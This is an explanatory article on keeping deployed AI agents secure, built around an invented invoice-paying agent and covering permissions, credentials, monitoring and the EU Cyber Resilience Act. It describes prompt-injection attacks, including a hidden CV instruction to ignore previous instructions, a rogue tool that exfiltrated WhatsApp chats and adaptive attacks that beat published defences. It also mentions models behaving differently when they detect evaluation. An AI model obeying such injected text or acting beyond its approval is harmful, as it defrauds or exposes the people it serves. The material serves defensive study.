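# Keeping deployed AI agents secure over time: permissions, audit records and responsibility

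## What a deployed AI agent consists of and who controls each part

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. Companies use agents to write and run code, manage files and carry out office tasks that span several programs. Keeping an agent secure means deciding what it may access and do, enforcing those limits while it works, and keeping records good enough to reconstruct what happened if something goes wrong. Much of this is ordinary computer security, and some of the ideas are fifty years old. Language models also introduced a new problem because text an agent reads can change what it does.

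The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that "AI agent" has no settled definition. Its working definition is "a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks" for a user.

In this invented example, a company receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month in a shared mailbox. An agent reads the mailbox, matches each invoice to a purchase order (the company's record of what it agreed to buy) and is allowed to pay known suppliers up to 5,000 euros per invoice. It leaves any invoice outside those limits for a clerk in the accounts department.

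### The parts, and the loop that joins them

An AI agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and puts out text. The model cannot open a mailbox or move money. *How tool use works*, the AI company Anthropic's documentation for programmers, says that the model "never runs anything on its own."

To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request that gives the tool's name and inputs, such as the order-lookup tool and order number 4471. The harness, which is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and working environment, then runs the tool. The tool contacts the target system, in this case the company's database of orders, and presents a credential, which is a key, password or token that lets software into a system. The database returns the order. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which outputs either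 another request or a final answer. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

In this arrangement, the model receives a description of each tool and the results of using it, but not the tool's code, and it doesn't need the credential either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends using long-lived credentials only outside the context window, the text that the model processes at each call. A password that never enters that text cannot leak through the model's answers.

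Writers use "harness" in a narrower and a wider sense. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and defines the harness as the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, uses the term for all the running software between the model's output and the outside world, including the software that carries state from one call to the next, restricts actions and stores memory. The wider sense suits security better because this software turns the model's proposed actions, such as payments, into real ones.

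The harness also affects how well the agent works, so replacing it produces, for practical purposes, a different agent. Liu cites an early demonstration in which running the model GPT-3.5 in an iterative loop raised its score on a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1%, above the score of the newer GPT-4 without a loop.

OpenAI warns that the harness does not isolate the agent by itself; isolation depends on the environment, meaning the machine the agent runs on and the files and networks that machine can reach. If the invoice agent has a file-reading tool and runs on a server that also holds the payroll, it can read the payroll too unless something on the server blocks it.

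### Chatbots and fixed-rule software

An AI agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats, whereas a chatbot gives an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and amount, chooses a category and submits the claim. The company's system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent may determine that it lacks the cap amount and ask the user whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again, even though nobody programmed that step.

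OpenAI compares how an employee, fixed-rule software and an agent would each handle an invoice, in a process much like the one above. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the vendor record, and asks someone when a detail looks odd. Fixed-rule software applies the same checks to every invoice and stops at anything its rules do not cover, so it would have stopped at the flag in the earlier example. An agent interprets the invoice and the related letters, then decides what to do next.

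Suppose the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoice processing depends on it. The employee would recognise renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone more senior, and the software would halt. The agent may infer that renewal helps with its task and try to pay. Even if the vendor is permitted and the amount is within the limit, nobody gave the agent authority to bind the company to a contract. This can happen without an attacker or a malfunction.

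A company can partly choose where its system falls on this range. Liu distinguishes a workflow, in which programmers write the sequence of steps and the model fills in some of them, from a harness, which sets the conditions under which the model chooses its own steps. Many production systems combine the two. The invoice company could use a model to read the PDFs and leave matching and payment to ordinary code. Government security agencies would probably prefer that. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers is hard to describe that way, even with a limit of 5,000 euros.

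### Who can change which part

Four parties share control. The developer trains and supplies the model. The platform operator runs the harness and the service around the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and decides what it may reach, and the user gives it a task. In the invented example all four are separate:

| Party | In the invoice example | What it can change |
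|---|---|---|
| Developer | The AI company that supplies the model | The model's abilities and trained habits, such as how readily it pauses to ask; which versions stay available |
| Platform operator | A software firm that rents out the invoice agent | The text sent to the model at each call, the checks on its requests, the storage of records and credentials |
| Deployer | The company that receives the invoices | The mailbox and systems within reach, the list of known suppliers, the 5,000-euro limit, who may use the agent |
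| User | A clerk in the accounts department | The task, and any settings that the deployer leaves open |

Often one company fills several of these roles. A deployer that runs the harness on its own servers is its own platform operator. It manages the credentials and access controls itself, while the developer receives text and returns the model's output. If the deployer rents a finished agent from the developer, the developer has to secure the service, keep customers' data separate and protect any credentials it stores. According to OpenAI, the deployer still decides who may start the agent, which data and applications it may use, and when someone has to approve an action.

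The provider and the customer often each run part of an agent, which can cause confusion. The harness may run at the provider while a connector, a small program that gives access to internal systems, runs inside the customer's network. The customer remains responsible for that connector even when a remote agent sends the request. Conversely, when the customer runs the harness, Anthropic still runs the code for a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The customer's software usually receives the result only after the search has finished, so a check in the customer's harness would come too late to stop an individual search.

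Users can have finer control than the table suggests. In Anthropic's apps, they can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. Some parties fall outside the four. The Frontier Model Forum lists toolmakers separately, along with the merchants and websites that an agent deals with. A toolmaker can alter what its tool returns, and that text goes straight into the model's context. Any of these parties can change its part after launch, and controlling a part does not by itself determine who is legally responsible for the outcome.

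### Who is acting, and what it may do

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which verifies who is making a request, from authorization, which determines what that party may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines both terms, describing authorization as granting a "principal" access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds the permissions, so it is also "the unit of accountability in a computer system."

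*Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of the paper, uses an airline as an example. A reservation agent can book and cancel seats for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print a flight's passenger list. The airline might withhold that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Both employees can prove who they are, and they differ only in what the airline authorizes them to do.

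Software agents make both checks harder. If the invoice agent logs in with a clerk's password, the payment records will show the clerk paying, and nobody can later tell which of them made the payment. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, outlines a project to give agents identities that access systems can distinguish from human ones, and to link each agent to the user behind it. Authorization is the harder of the two checks. A credential that admits the agent to the payment system does not establish that a particular payment belongs to its task, which is how a payment for the lapsed subscription can get through. It is debatable how new these problems are. In a post that draws on public comments about the draft, NIST says many of them have plagued identity management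 for decades.

The 1975 paper is also the source of the rule of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. Under this rule, the invoice agent could read only one mailbox, look up orders but not edit them, and pay suppliers on the list but not add names to it.

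For a program with fixed steps, an engineer can mostly tell from the code what access it needs, but the invoice agent chooses its steps as it runs. Booth and colleagues raise the open question of how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions an agent will need.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Someone may find a way to use an agent's privileges, however narrow they are. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the software architect Norm Hardy told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so staff had given it permission to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's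 billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The customer had no special access and did not break in. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler, which had both its own permission over the directory and the permission of whoever ran it, but no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. A trusted program tricked into using its access for someone who lacks that access has been called a confused deputy ever since. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Customers would give the compiler a token for their own output file, and a customer without a token for the billing file could not get the compiler to write to it.

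Prompt injection can put an agent in the compiler's position. An attacker places text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum calls the attack direct when a user types the text in, and indirect when the system retrieves it in a web page, document or tool result. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply.

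This happens because the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV reach the model as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nothing in that process enforces a boundary between instructions and data. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, looks similar. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the input as data whatever it contains. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix and calls them "inherently confusable", unlike Hardy's compiler, which could be repaired. On that view, a designer should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

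Despite that doubt about the model, the software around it can still be strict. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's command into code in a restricted language. It also tracks the source of each piece of data, so that text from a stranger's email cannot silently override the command.

Anyone can email the invoice agent, which is authorized to make payments from the company's account. A stranger without that authority could try to use the agent's by sending a PDF with a hidden line telling it to treat the sender as a known supplier. Attackers can also get in through the tools an agent uses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to modify contracts and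 approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

### One ordinary payment

On most days nothing like this happens. Suppose a stationery firm on the list of known suppliers sends an invoice for 1,840 euros (these details are also invented).

1. The invoice arrives in the shared mailbox. The harness starts a task and sends the model its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and a notice that a message has come in.
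2. The model outputs a request to read the message. The harness checks that the agent may read this mailbox and runs the mail tool, which presents the agent's credential. The mail server authenticates the agent, confirms that it has read access and returns the message with its attachment.
3. From the attachment the model extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the order number, 4471. It outputs a request to look up that order. The order database returns an entry for paper and toner at 1,840 euros, delivered and unpaid.
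4. The two amounts match, so the model outputs a payment request with the supplier's number, the invoice number and the amount. It supplies no bank account. The payment system takes that from the company's own supplier list.
5. The harness compares the request with the deployer's limits. The supplier is on the list and the amount is below 5,000 euros, so the harness runs the payment tool.
6. The payment system authenticates the agent by its credential, applies the same two limits itself, makes the transfer and returns a reference number.
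7. The harness adds the reference number to the conversation and calls the model once more. The model outputs a short note that it has paid the invoice, with no further request for a tool, and the loop ends.

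## Why approval at launch does not last

Suppose that the company's security team tested the invoice agent for two weeks before it paid its first supplier. The testers sent it forged invoices and PDFs with hidden instructions, checked what its credentials let it access, and signed a form approving it for use. Their approval was based on a particular model with particular tools and access, tested against the attacks they could think of, in an office where a clerk looked over the payments every Friday.

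The launch approval form becomes unreliable because an agent's security depends on how all its parts work together, and some of those parts change after launch, often because of a decision by someone who never saw the form. The changed system may be just as safe or safer, but nobody has checked. Ordinary software has the same problem, but an agent has more parts that can change without any action by the deployer.

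### The model is replaced

In December 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser for all users. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker the company had built, a language model that learned by trial and error to write prompt injections. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on a simulation of the agent, reads a trace of what the agent did and revises the draft, several times over. In one demonstration it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI trained the new model against attacks of this kind and shipped it with stronger safeguards.

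The new model was probably better for users, but a company that had tested Atlas in November had tested the old one. More training does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. He notes that a large collection of attacks may contain the same attack many times over. A deployer cannot tell whether an update helped or hurt without rerunning its own tests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that an operator can go back to one it knows behaves well.

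### A tool gains a new function

In April 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated how a tool can become malicious after a user has connected it. They used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, in which each tool comes with a description that the model reads. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts how the researchers ran a legitimate WhatsApp tool beside a rogue one that offered a "random fact of the day". The rogue tool's description looked harmless at first, but later changed to include instructions for the agent to send the user's WhatsApp conversations to an attacker's phone number. The agent sent them through the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved, so the attack needed no approval for the rogue one.

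An honest toolmaker can create a similar gap. Suppose the maker of the invoice company's order-lookup tool releases a version that can also edit orders. The tool keeps its name and credential, and the harness passes the new description to the model at the next call. Before the update, the agent could pay an invoice only if it matched an order, but now it could change the order to match the invoice, unless the database account the tool uses is read-only.

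The six agencies recommend keeping an allow list of approved tools and versions, and checking regularly that those versions are still secure. A list of tool names alone would have let the new version through.

### Permissions accumulate

Broad access often builds up through small requests. In March the clerks want the agent to compare invoices with contracts, so the IT department lets it read the contracts folder. In June suppliers keep asking when they will be paid, so the agent gets permission to send email. Both requests are sensible, but whoever approves one doesn't consider the other. By July, an agent that reads mail from strangers can open confidential contracts and send messages outside the company. A hidden instruction in a PDF could get it to email a contract to a competitor, which neither permission alone would have allowed.

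*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that carry information and permissions from one task to the next. If an agent starts afresh every time, a designer can consider each task alone and conclude that the agent is behaving well if the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorized. That reasoning fails once something stored earlier can authorize a later action. A saved credential, for example, can grant access "long after the user intended it to lapse". Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works on the subject and judged that researchers had concentrated more on how agents accumulate and retrieve such records than on how to govern or give them up. They do not present their collection as a complete count of the field, so it measures this imbalance only roughly.

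Software can also keep acting on an old decision. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to its customer-support agent without a thorough review and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps using authorization decisions it stored earlier, so the attacker reaches account functions that should have required a fresh check for every request. The attacker then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies call this exploiting a stale "allow" decision.

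### Attackers adapt to the defence

The invoice company's testers used the injections they knew about. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how reliable such tests are by attacking 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules). Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers chose and tuned attacks for each defence, mostly with automated methods that propose an attack, score the result and try again. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

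Two of the defences mark the trusted instructions or repeat them after the untrusted text. Attacks from a benchmark's fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

The experiments show that a good score against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who studies it and keeps trying. The numbers don't give the odds that a malicious email will work on a particular company. The researchers assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and, in some settings, full access to the model's internals. They also caution that results for different defences may not be comparable.

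*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues that tested eight defences against indirect prompt injection. Adaptive attacks beat each of them more than half the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

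Outside the laboratory, detections of indirect prompt injection by the security company Check Point rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles. Some of that rise may come from better detection. Attackers have also begun planting malicious configuration files that an agent reloads in later sessions, so one successful attack can continue to affect the agent.

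OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, shares that doubt. OpenAI hopes to find attacks before outsiders do and patch them quickly, which makes each new attack more expensive. David C puts more weight on design. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model, and he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. With either approach, the testers' result from launch day becomes less useful as attackers learn.

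### Other systems come to trust the output

An agent can become more dangerous even if nobody changes it. The full scenario of the procurement agent mentioned earlier, from the Five Eyes agencies' May 2026 guidance, shows how.

Suppose an organisation deploys an agent as a low-risk tool, gives it broad access to avoid friction, and checks its permissions only once, when it goes live. Over the following months, more agents act on its output without checking it. If an attacker then takes over the agent and starts changing contracts and approving payments, no alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate, which delays discovery further.

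A later check could have interrupted this at several points. Someone reviewing permissions would have asked whether the agent still needed to edit contracts as well as read them. Someone reviewing the tool might have noticed that the "low-risk" label covered what the tool did but not what an attacker could reach through it. A list of the systems that used the agent's output would have shown how many now acted on it without checking it. Each step in the scenario is an ordinary lapse, but the scenario is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

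The invoice company could drift the same way. At launch, a clerk reads the agent's note that an invoice "matches order 4471". A year later, the warehouse has its own agent, which reads the notes and releases the next order to any supplier whose invoice matched. A wrong note that once took up a few minutes of a clerk's time can now cause the warehouse agent to release goods by mistake.

### What practitioners told NIST

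*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-4, examines how organisations monitor AI systems after release and what gets in their way. The team first reviewed 23 papers on monitoring, then held three workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 participants from US federal agencies, another had 26 invited outside specialists, and the largest had 157 attendees. In total, about 200 outside experts took part. Suggestions from attendees and further searches then expanded the review to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

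That sorting produced six kinds of monitoring. The right-hand column applies them to the invented invoice agent.

| Kind of monitoring | What it asks | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How often the agent matches an invoice to the wrong order |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Delays and failed calls to the order database |
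| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether clerks can follow the agent's notes |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Hidden instructions in attachments; odd payment requests |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and internal rules? | Whether payment records satisfy the auditors |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | What happens to small suppliers if many companies' agents pay late |

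Rao and colleagues give several reasons why tests before release miss what happens in real use. Testers mostly work in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of things users and other systems will do. A model can also respond differently to the same input, so the invoice agent might ignore a hidden instruction on Monday and follow it on Tuesday. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use. Benchmarks, the most common kind of test, also don't measure the larger systems of servers, tools and classifiers in which companies embed models.

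Participants also complained about the pace of change. One described the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" while making sure someone could monitor each new feature and check it against policy before it went live. Rao and colleagues quote a paper in which Manheim and colleagues doubt whether standards written today will be sufficient in a year.

The NIST work describes what experts worry about and does not measure how often deployed systems fail. The team worked from notes of the discussions and stopped searching for papers in June 2025, so the work omits later research on agents. Its most useful finding may be how little is settled. Nearly everyone agreed that monitoring is necessary, but participants were still asking who should do it and who should fix the problems it finds. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said. Monitoring also takes money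 and skilled staff, and the logs can expose private information.

### Could limits in software settle the matter?

A good objection to all this rechecking is that ordinary code around the model could enforce the limits, and then the model's output shouldn't matter. Much of the trouble comes from the model, which attackers can confuse and developers can replace. An engineer could verify the surrounding code once, and the result would hold until the code changed. CaMeL, the design that tracks where each piece of data came from, attempts this kind of protection. David C also puts safeguards that don't depend on a language model ahead of attempts to filter out malicious text.

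Experiments in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* support the objection. The one defence that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Three commercial models protected only by their default safety settings leaked every secret the researchers had planted.

The invoice agent already has a limit of this sort, because the payment system takes the bank account from the company's supplier list and not from the model. No email, however cleverly worded, can make the agent pay into an account that isn't on the list, even if the developer replaces the model or attackers spend a year improving their injections. The objection therefore holds for those two changes. A company takes an unnecessary risk if it relies on a well-trained model where a few lines of code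 would do.

Now suppose the company gives the agent a tool for updating supplier records, including bank details, so that clerks no longer have to type in new addresses. The payment code is unchanged and still takes the account from the list, but the original guarantee assumed that only people could edit that list. A forged letter about "our new bank account" could now lead the agent to change the list and then pay a genuine invoice into the forger's account.

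A policy change can have a similar effect without any new tool. If the company raises the payment limit from 5,000 to 20,000 euros, every check still works, but the agent can lose four times as much on a single invoice. The filter from the experiments depends on someone specifying what counts as secret. It also covers only the responses that pass through it, so an agent that gains an email tool may be able to bypass it.

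A guarantee in code lasts only as long as the assumptions behind it. This is still a large improvement on trusting the model, because the company can write down assumptions such as which tools the agent has, who can edit the supplier list and how high the limit is. Someone then has to check those assumptions against the system whenever either changes.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

In the European Union, part of this continuing work is becoming a legal duty for companies that make software and hardware. The Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and its last provisions will apply from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*. From then on, manufacturers will have to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, which Article 13 sets at five years or more unless the product is likely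 to be used for less time. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the responsibility more loosely than the Act does, as covering a product's "full operational lifecycle".

The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The deadlines in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, are:

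- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem;
- a notification with general information and an initial assessment within 72 hours of becoming aware;
- a final report, due no later than 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

The manufacturer files the report through a single online platform, which passes it to the national response teams concerned. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was live by mid-September.

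Whether the Act covers an AI agent depends on how its maker supplies it. The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware together with any remote data processing that belongs to it. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programmes as examples. Using AI does not affect whether a product meets the definition.

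Remote processing counts under the EU Cyber Resilience Act if the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer either designed the software for it or is responsible for that software. The compliance site Sorena gives the Act's example of a mobile app that needs its maker's database service. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of the European Commission's July guidance, lists cloud computing as a typical case and excludes the manufacturer's internal systems, such as personnel software.

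The Act therefore appears to cover both the program and the cloud service when a company sells an agent as a desktop program with a harness in its own cloud. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model from a separate developer. The agent can't work without the model, but the seller didn't design it and may not be responsible for it in the Act's sense. The Act probably doesn't cover an agent that customers reach only through a web browser, because there is no product for the remote service to belong to.

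The reporting rules are hard to apply to prompt injection. The deadline for the final report on a vulnerability depends on when a fix becomes available, but retraining a model may block the attacks its developer knows about without removing the underlying weakness.

The duties also fall on manufacturers. The invoice company uses an agent but sells no software, so the Act does not require it to review the access to contracts and email that its agent gained between March and June.

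## Grant, narrow and revoke permissions

By July the invoice agent could read contracts and send email outside the company, but no single company document recorded both facts. The first step is to create an agent inventory, which lists every agent a company runs, who is responsible for it, what it is for, which systems it can reach and what it can do in each. The invoice agent's entry might look like this (the details are invented).

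| Item | Entry for the invoice agent, July |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of accounts |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to orders and pay those within the limits |
| Reachable systems | Shared mailbox, order database, supplier list, payment system, contracts folder |
| Possible actions | Read mail from anyone; look up orders; pay listed suppliers up to 5,000 euros each time; read contracts; email anyone |

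The last row takes the most work because it must be based on what the agent's credentials allow, not on the agent's purpose. If the order tool's database account has write access, "edit orders" belongs in the row, even though no clerk has ever asked for an edit. The completed row makes the problem from June easy to see.

The owner has to be a named person with the power to take access away. Without one, credentials stay active after the project that needed them ends. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that agents may find these credentials and use them to gain access beyond their own. Agents that employees run on their own machines, under their own accounts, are the hardest to list because the company cannot tell the agents' activity from the employees' own.

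### A separate identity for the agent

People commonly give an agent their own password because that is the quickest way to get it working. The agent then has all of that person's access. If a clerk in accounts can change suppliers' bank details, an agent that logs in as the clerk can too, even if its inventory entry doesn't list that permission. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the user or system that operates it. The post also points to a newer risk, that an agent could ask the user for login details through the Model Context Protocol, which lets agents request more input during a task. The protocol's text warns against using this feature for sensitive information.

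Booth and colleagues list the standards NIST is considering. One is SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities, so they can prove their identity without a password. They also list SPIRE, software that checks which program is running before issuing it a SPIFFE identity. A third entry, SCIM, is a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across many systems, which would let a company retire an agent everywhere in one step.

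The Coalition for Secure AI's *agentic identity and access control* (2026) goes further and proposes a short-lived identity bound to facts that a system can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Systems would check those facts at every critical operation. This would help detect the silent model replacements described earlier, since a replaced model would no longer match the identity. But a company that rents its model would need the developer to agree to supply a signature for every update.

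The problem is harder when consumers use agents, because a shop doesn't control the identity of a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for signing in without passwords, is working on agent credentials that link back to a user, but NIST says that work is in its early phases.

### From a task to a payment

A standing permission stays valid until someone removes it, while a task-scoped permission covers one task and expires when that task ends. The invoice company can get most of the available improvement by replacing standing permissions with task-scoped ones wherever it can.

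Take the stationery firm's invoice for 1,840 euros again. Under a task-scoped design, the payment would go through these steps:

1. The invoice arrives and the harness starts a task. A token service, which the company runs separately from the agent, issues a task token naming the agent, the invoice, an expiry time and the person behind the task. Nobody presses a button when an invoice arrives, so the token names the head of accounts, who approved the rule that starts these tasks.
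2. The agent needs to pay. The harness presents the task token and proof of the agent's identity to the token service, which exchanges them for a credential that works only at the payment system, for ten minutes, for one payment of 1,840 euros to this supplier.
3. The payment system verifies the credential's signature and expiry time, confirms that it is the system named in it, and compares the request with what the credential permits. It does this for every request, including the second and third from the same agent.
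4. The credential expires, or someone revokes it first.

OAuth, the standard behind most "let this app access your account" screens, already supports much of this. Its Token Exchange extension handles the swap in the second step and records on whose behalf the new token is used. Older OAuth tokens carry broad scopes, roughly "may make payments", but another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can express "may pay this supplier 1,840 euros".

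The repeated check in the third step matters most for agents because they choose their actions as they go. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that systems should authorize each tool call separately instead of granting a broad credential once at start-up. Their reason is that the person who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the software holding the credential and the service receiving the request can all be different parties.

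### How long a stolen credential works

Most keys and tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Suppose a thief copies a credential as soon as the company issues it, and the company notices and revokes it six hours later. If the target system checks only the signature and expiry date, the credential works until it expires. If the system also checks for revocation, the credential works until it expires or the revocation takes effect, whichever comes first.

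| Stolen credential | Target ignores revocation | Target checks revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day key | 90 days | 6 hours |
| 10-minute token | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

The check cuts the time a stolen key works from 2,160 hours to six. It makes no difference for the token, which expired long before anyone noticed the theft. It would help with the token only if the company caught the theft within ten minutes.

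A target system may skip the revocation check because it can verify a signed token's signature by itself, which is fast and works even when the token service is down. A common compromise is to fetch a list of revoked tokens every few minutes. If the target refreshes the list every five minutes, a revoked token can keep working for up to five more minutes, which is half of the short token's ten-minute life.

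The ten-minute token is less safe than the table suggests if a thief controls the harness, because the thief can request a new token instead of losing access when the copied one expires. To cut off that access, the company would have to revoke the agent's identity and its open task tokens as well as the last credential issued.

In ten minutes, a thief making one 5,000-euro payment a second could send 600 payments worth 3 million euros, though only to suppliers on the company's list. If the token permits only a single payment of 1,840 euros, the thief can send no more than that. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the harm an agent could still cause with all limits enforced. Here, restricting the token to that one payment reduces the blast radius more than the expiry time does.

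A sender-constrained token is useless to someone who copies it from a log but doesn't have the holder's private key. Under a standard called DPoP, the holder has to prove with each request that it has that key. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), they cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

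### Why a check at start-up fails later

Short-lived tokens reduce the time in which an agent can act on a revoked permission, but they don't eliminate it. Suppose the harness confirms at 9:00 that a supplier is on the approved list, a clerk removes the supplier at 9:02, and the agent pays at 9:03. Checks on the invoice, order and amount would still pass because none of them changed, even though the agent no longer had permission to pay that supplier.

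Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes that the target system check permission at the moment of commit, the last point at which it could still withhold the change. Applied to the invoice agent, the payment system would require:

- a grant that is still live and names exactly this payment;
- unchanged premises, meaning the facts the grant relied on, such as the version of order 4471 that the approver saw;
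- finished dependencies, such as the warehouse's confirmation of delivery;
- a binding between the request and the grant, so that the supplier, invoice and amount all match;
- eligibility, meaning that nobody has cancelled the task in the meantime.

The same grant has to meet all five conditions. Suppose a clerk approves payment for an order of ten boxes. Someone changes the order to a hundred boxes, and a manager approves the new version but then withdraws the approval. A system that checks each condition separately finds one approval still in force (the clerk's) and one that matches the current order (the manager's), so it pays for a hundred boxes even though no approval in force covers that order.

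The permission check and the change also have to happen as one indivisible step. If the payment system checks first and pays a moment later, the permission could be revoked in between. Combining the steps is simple when one database holds both the permission and the payment. When separate services hold them, Santos-Grueiro has the permission service issue a reservation, which is a single-use token that covers only that exact change and expires quickly. A reservation can remain valid briefly after the permission behind it is revoked. If it lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the change happens at most τ + 2ε after the reservation is issued. If τ is one second and ε is five milliseconds, that limit is 1.01 seconds.

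The problem occurs in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in the coding and personal agents Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had hidden. In the other five, the product relied on an approval after a change that should have invalidated it. For example, one user approved running a script, and the product later ran it after someone had rewritten it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often.

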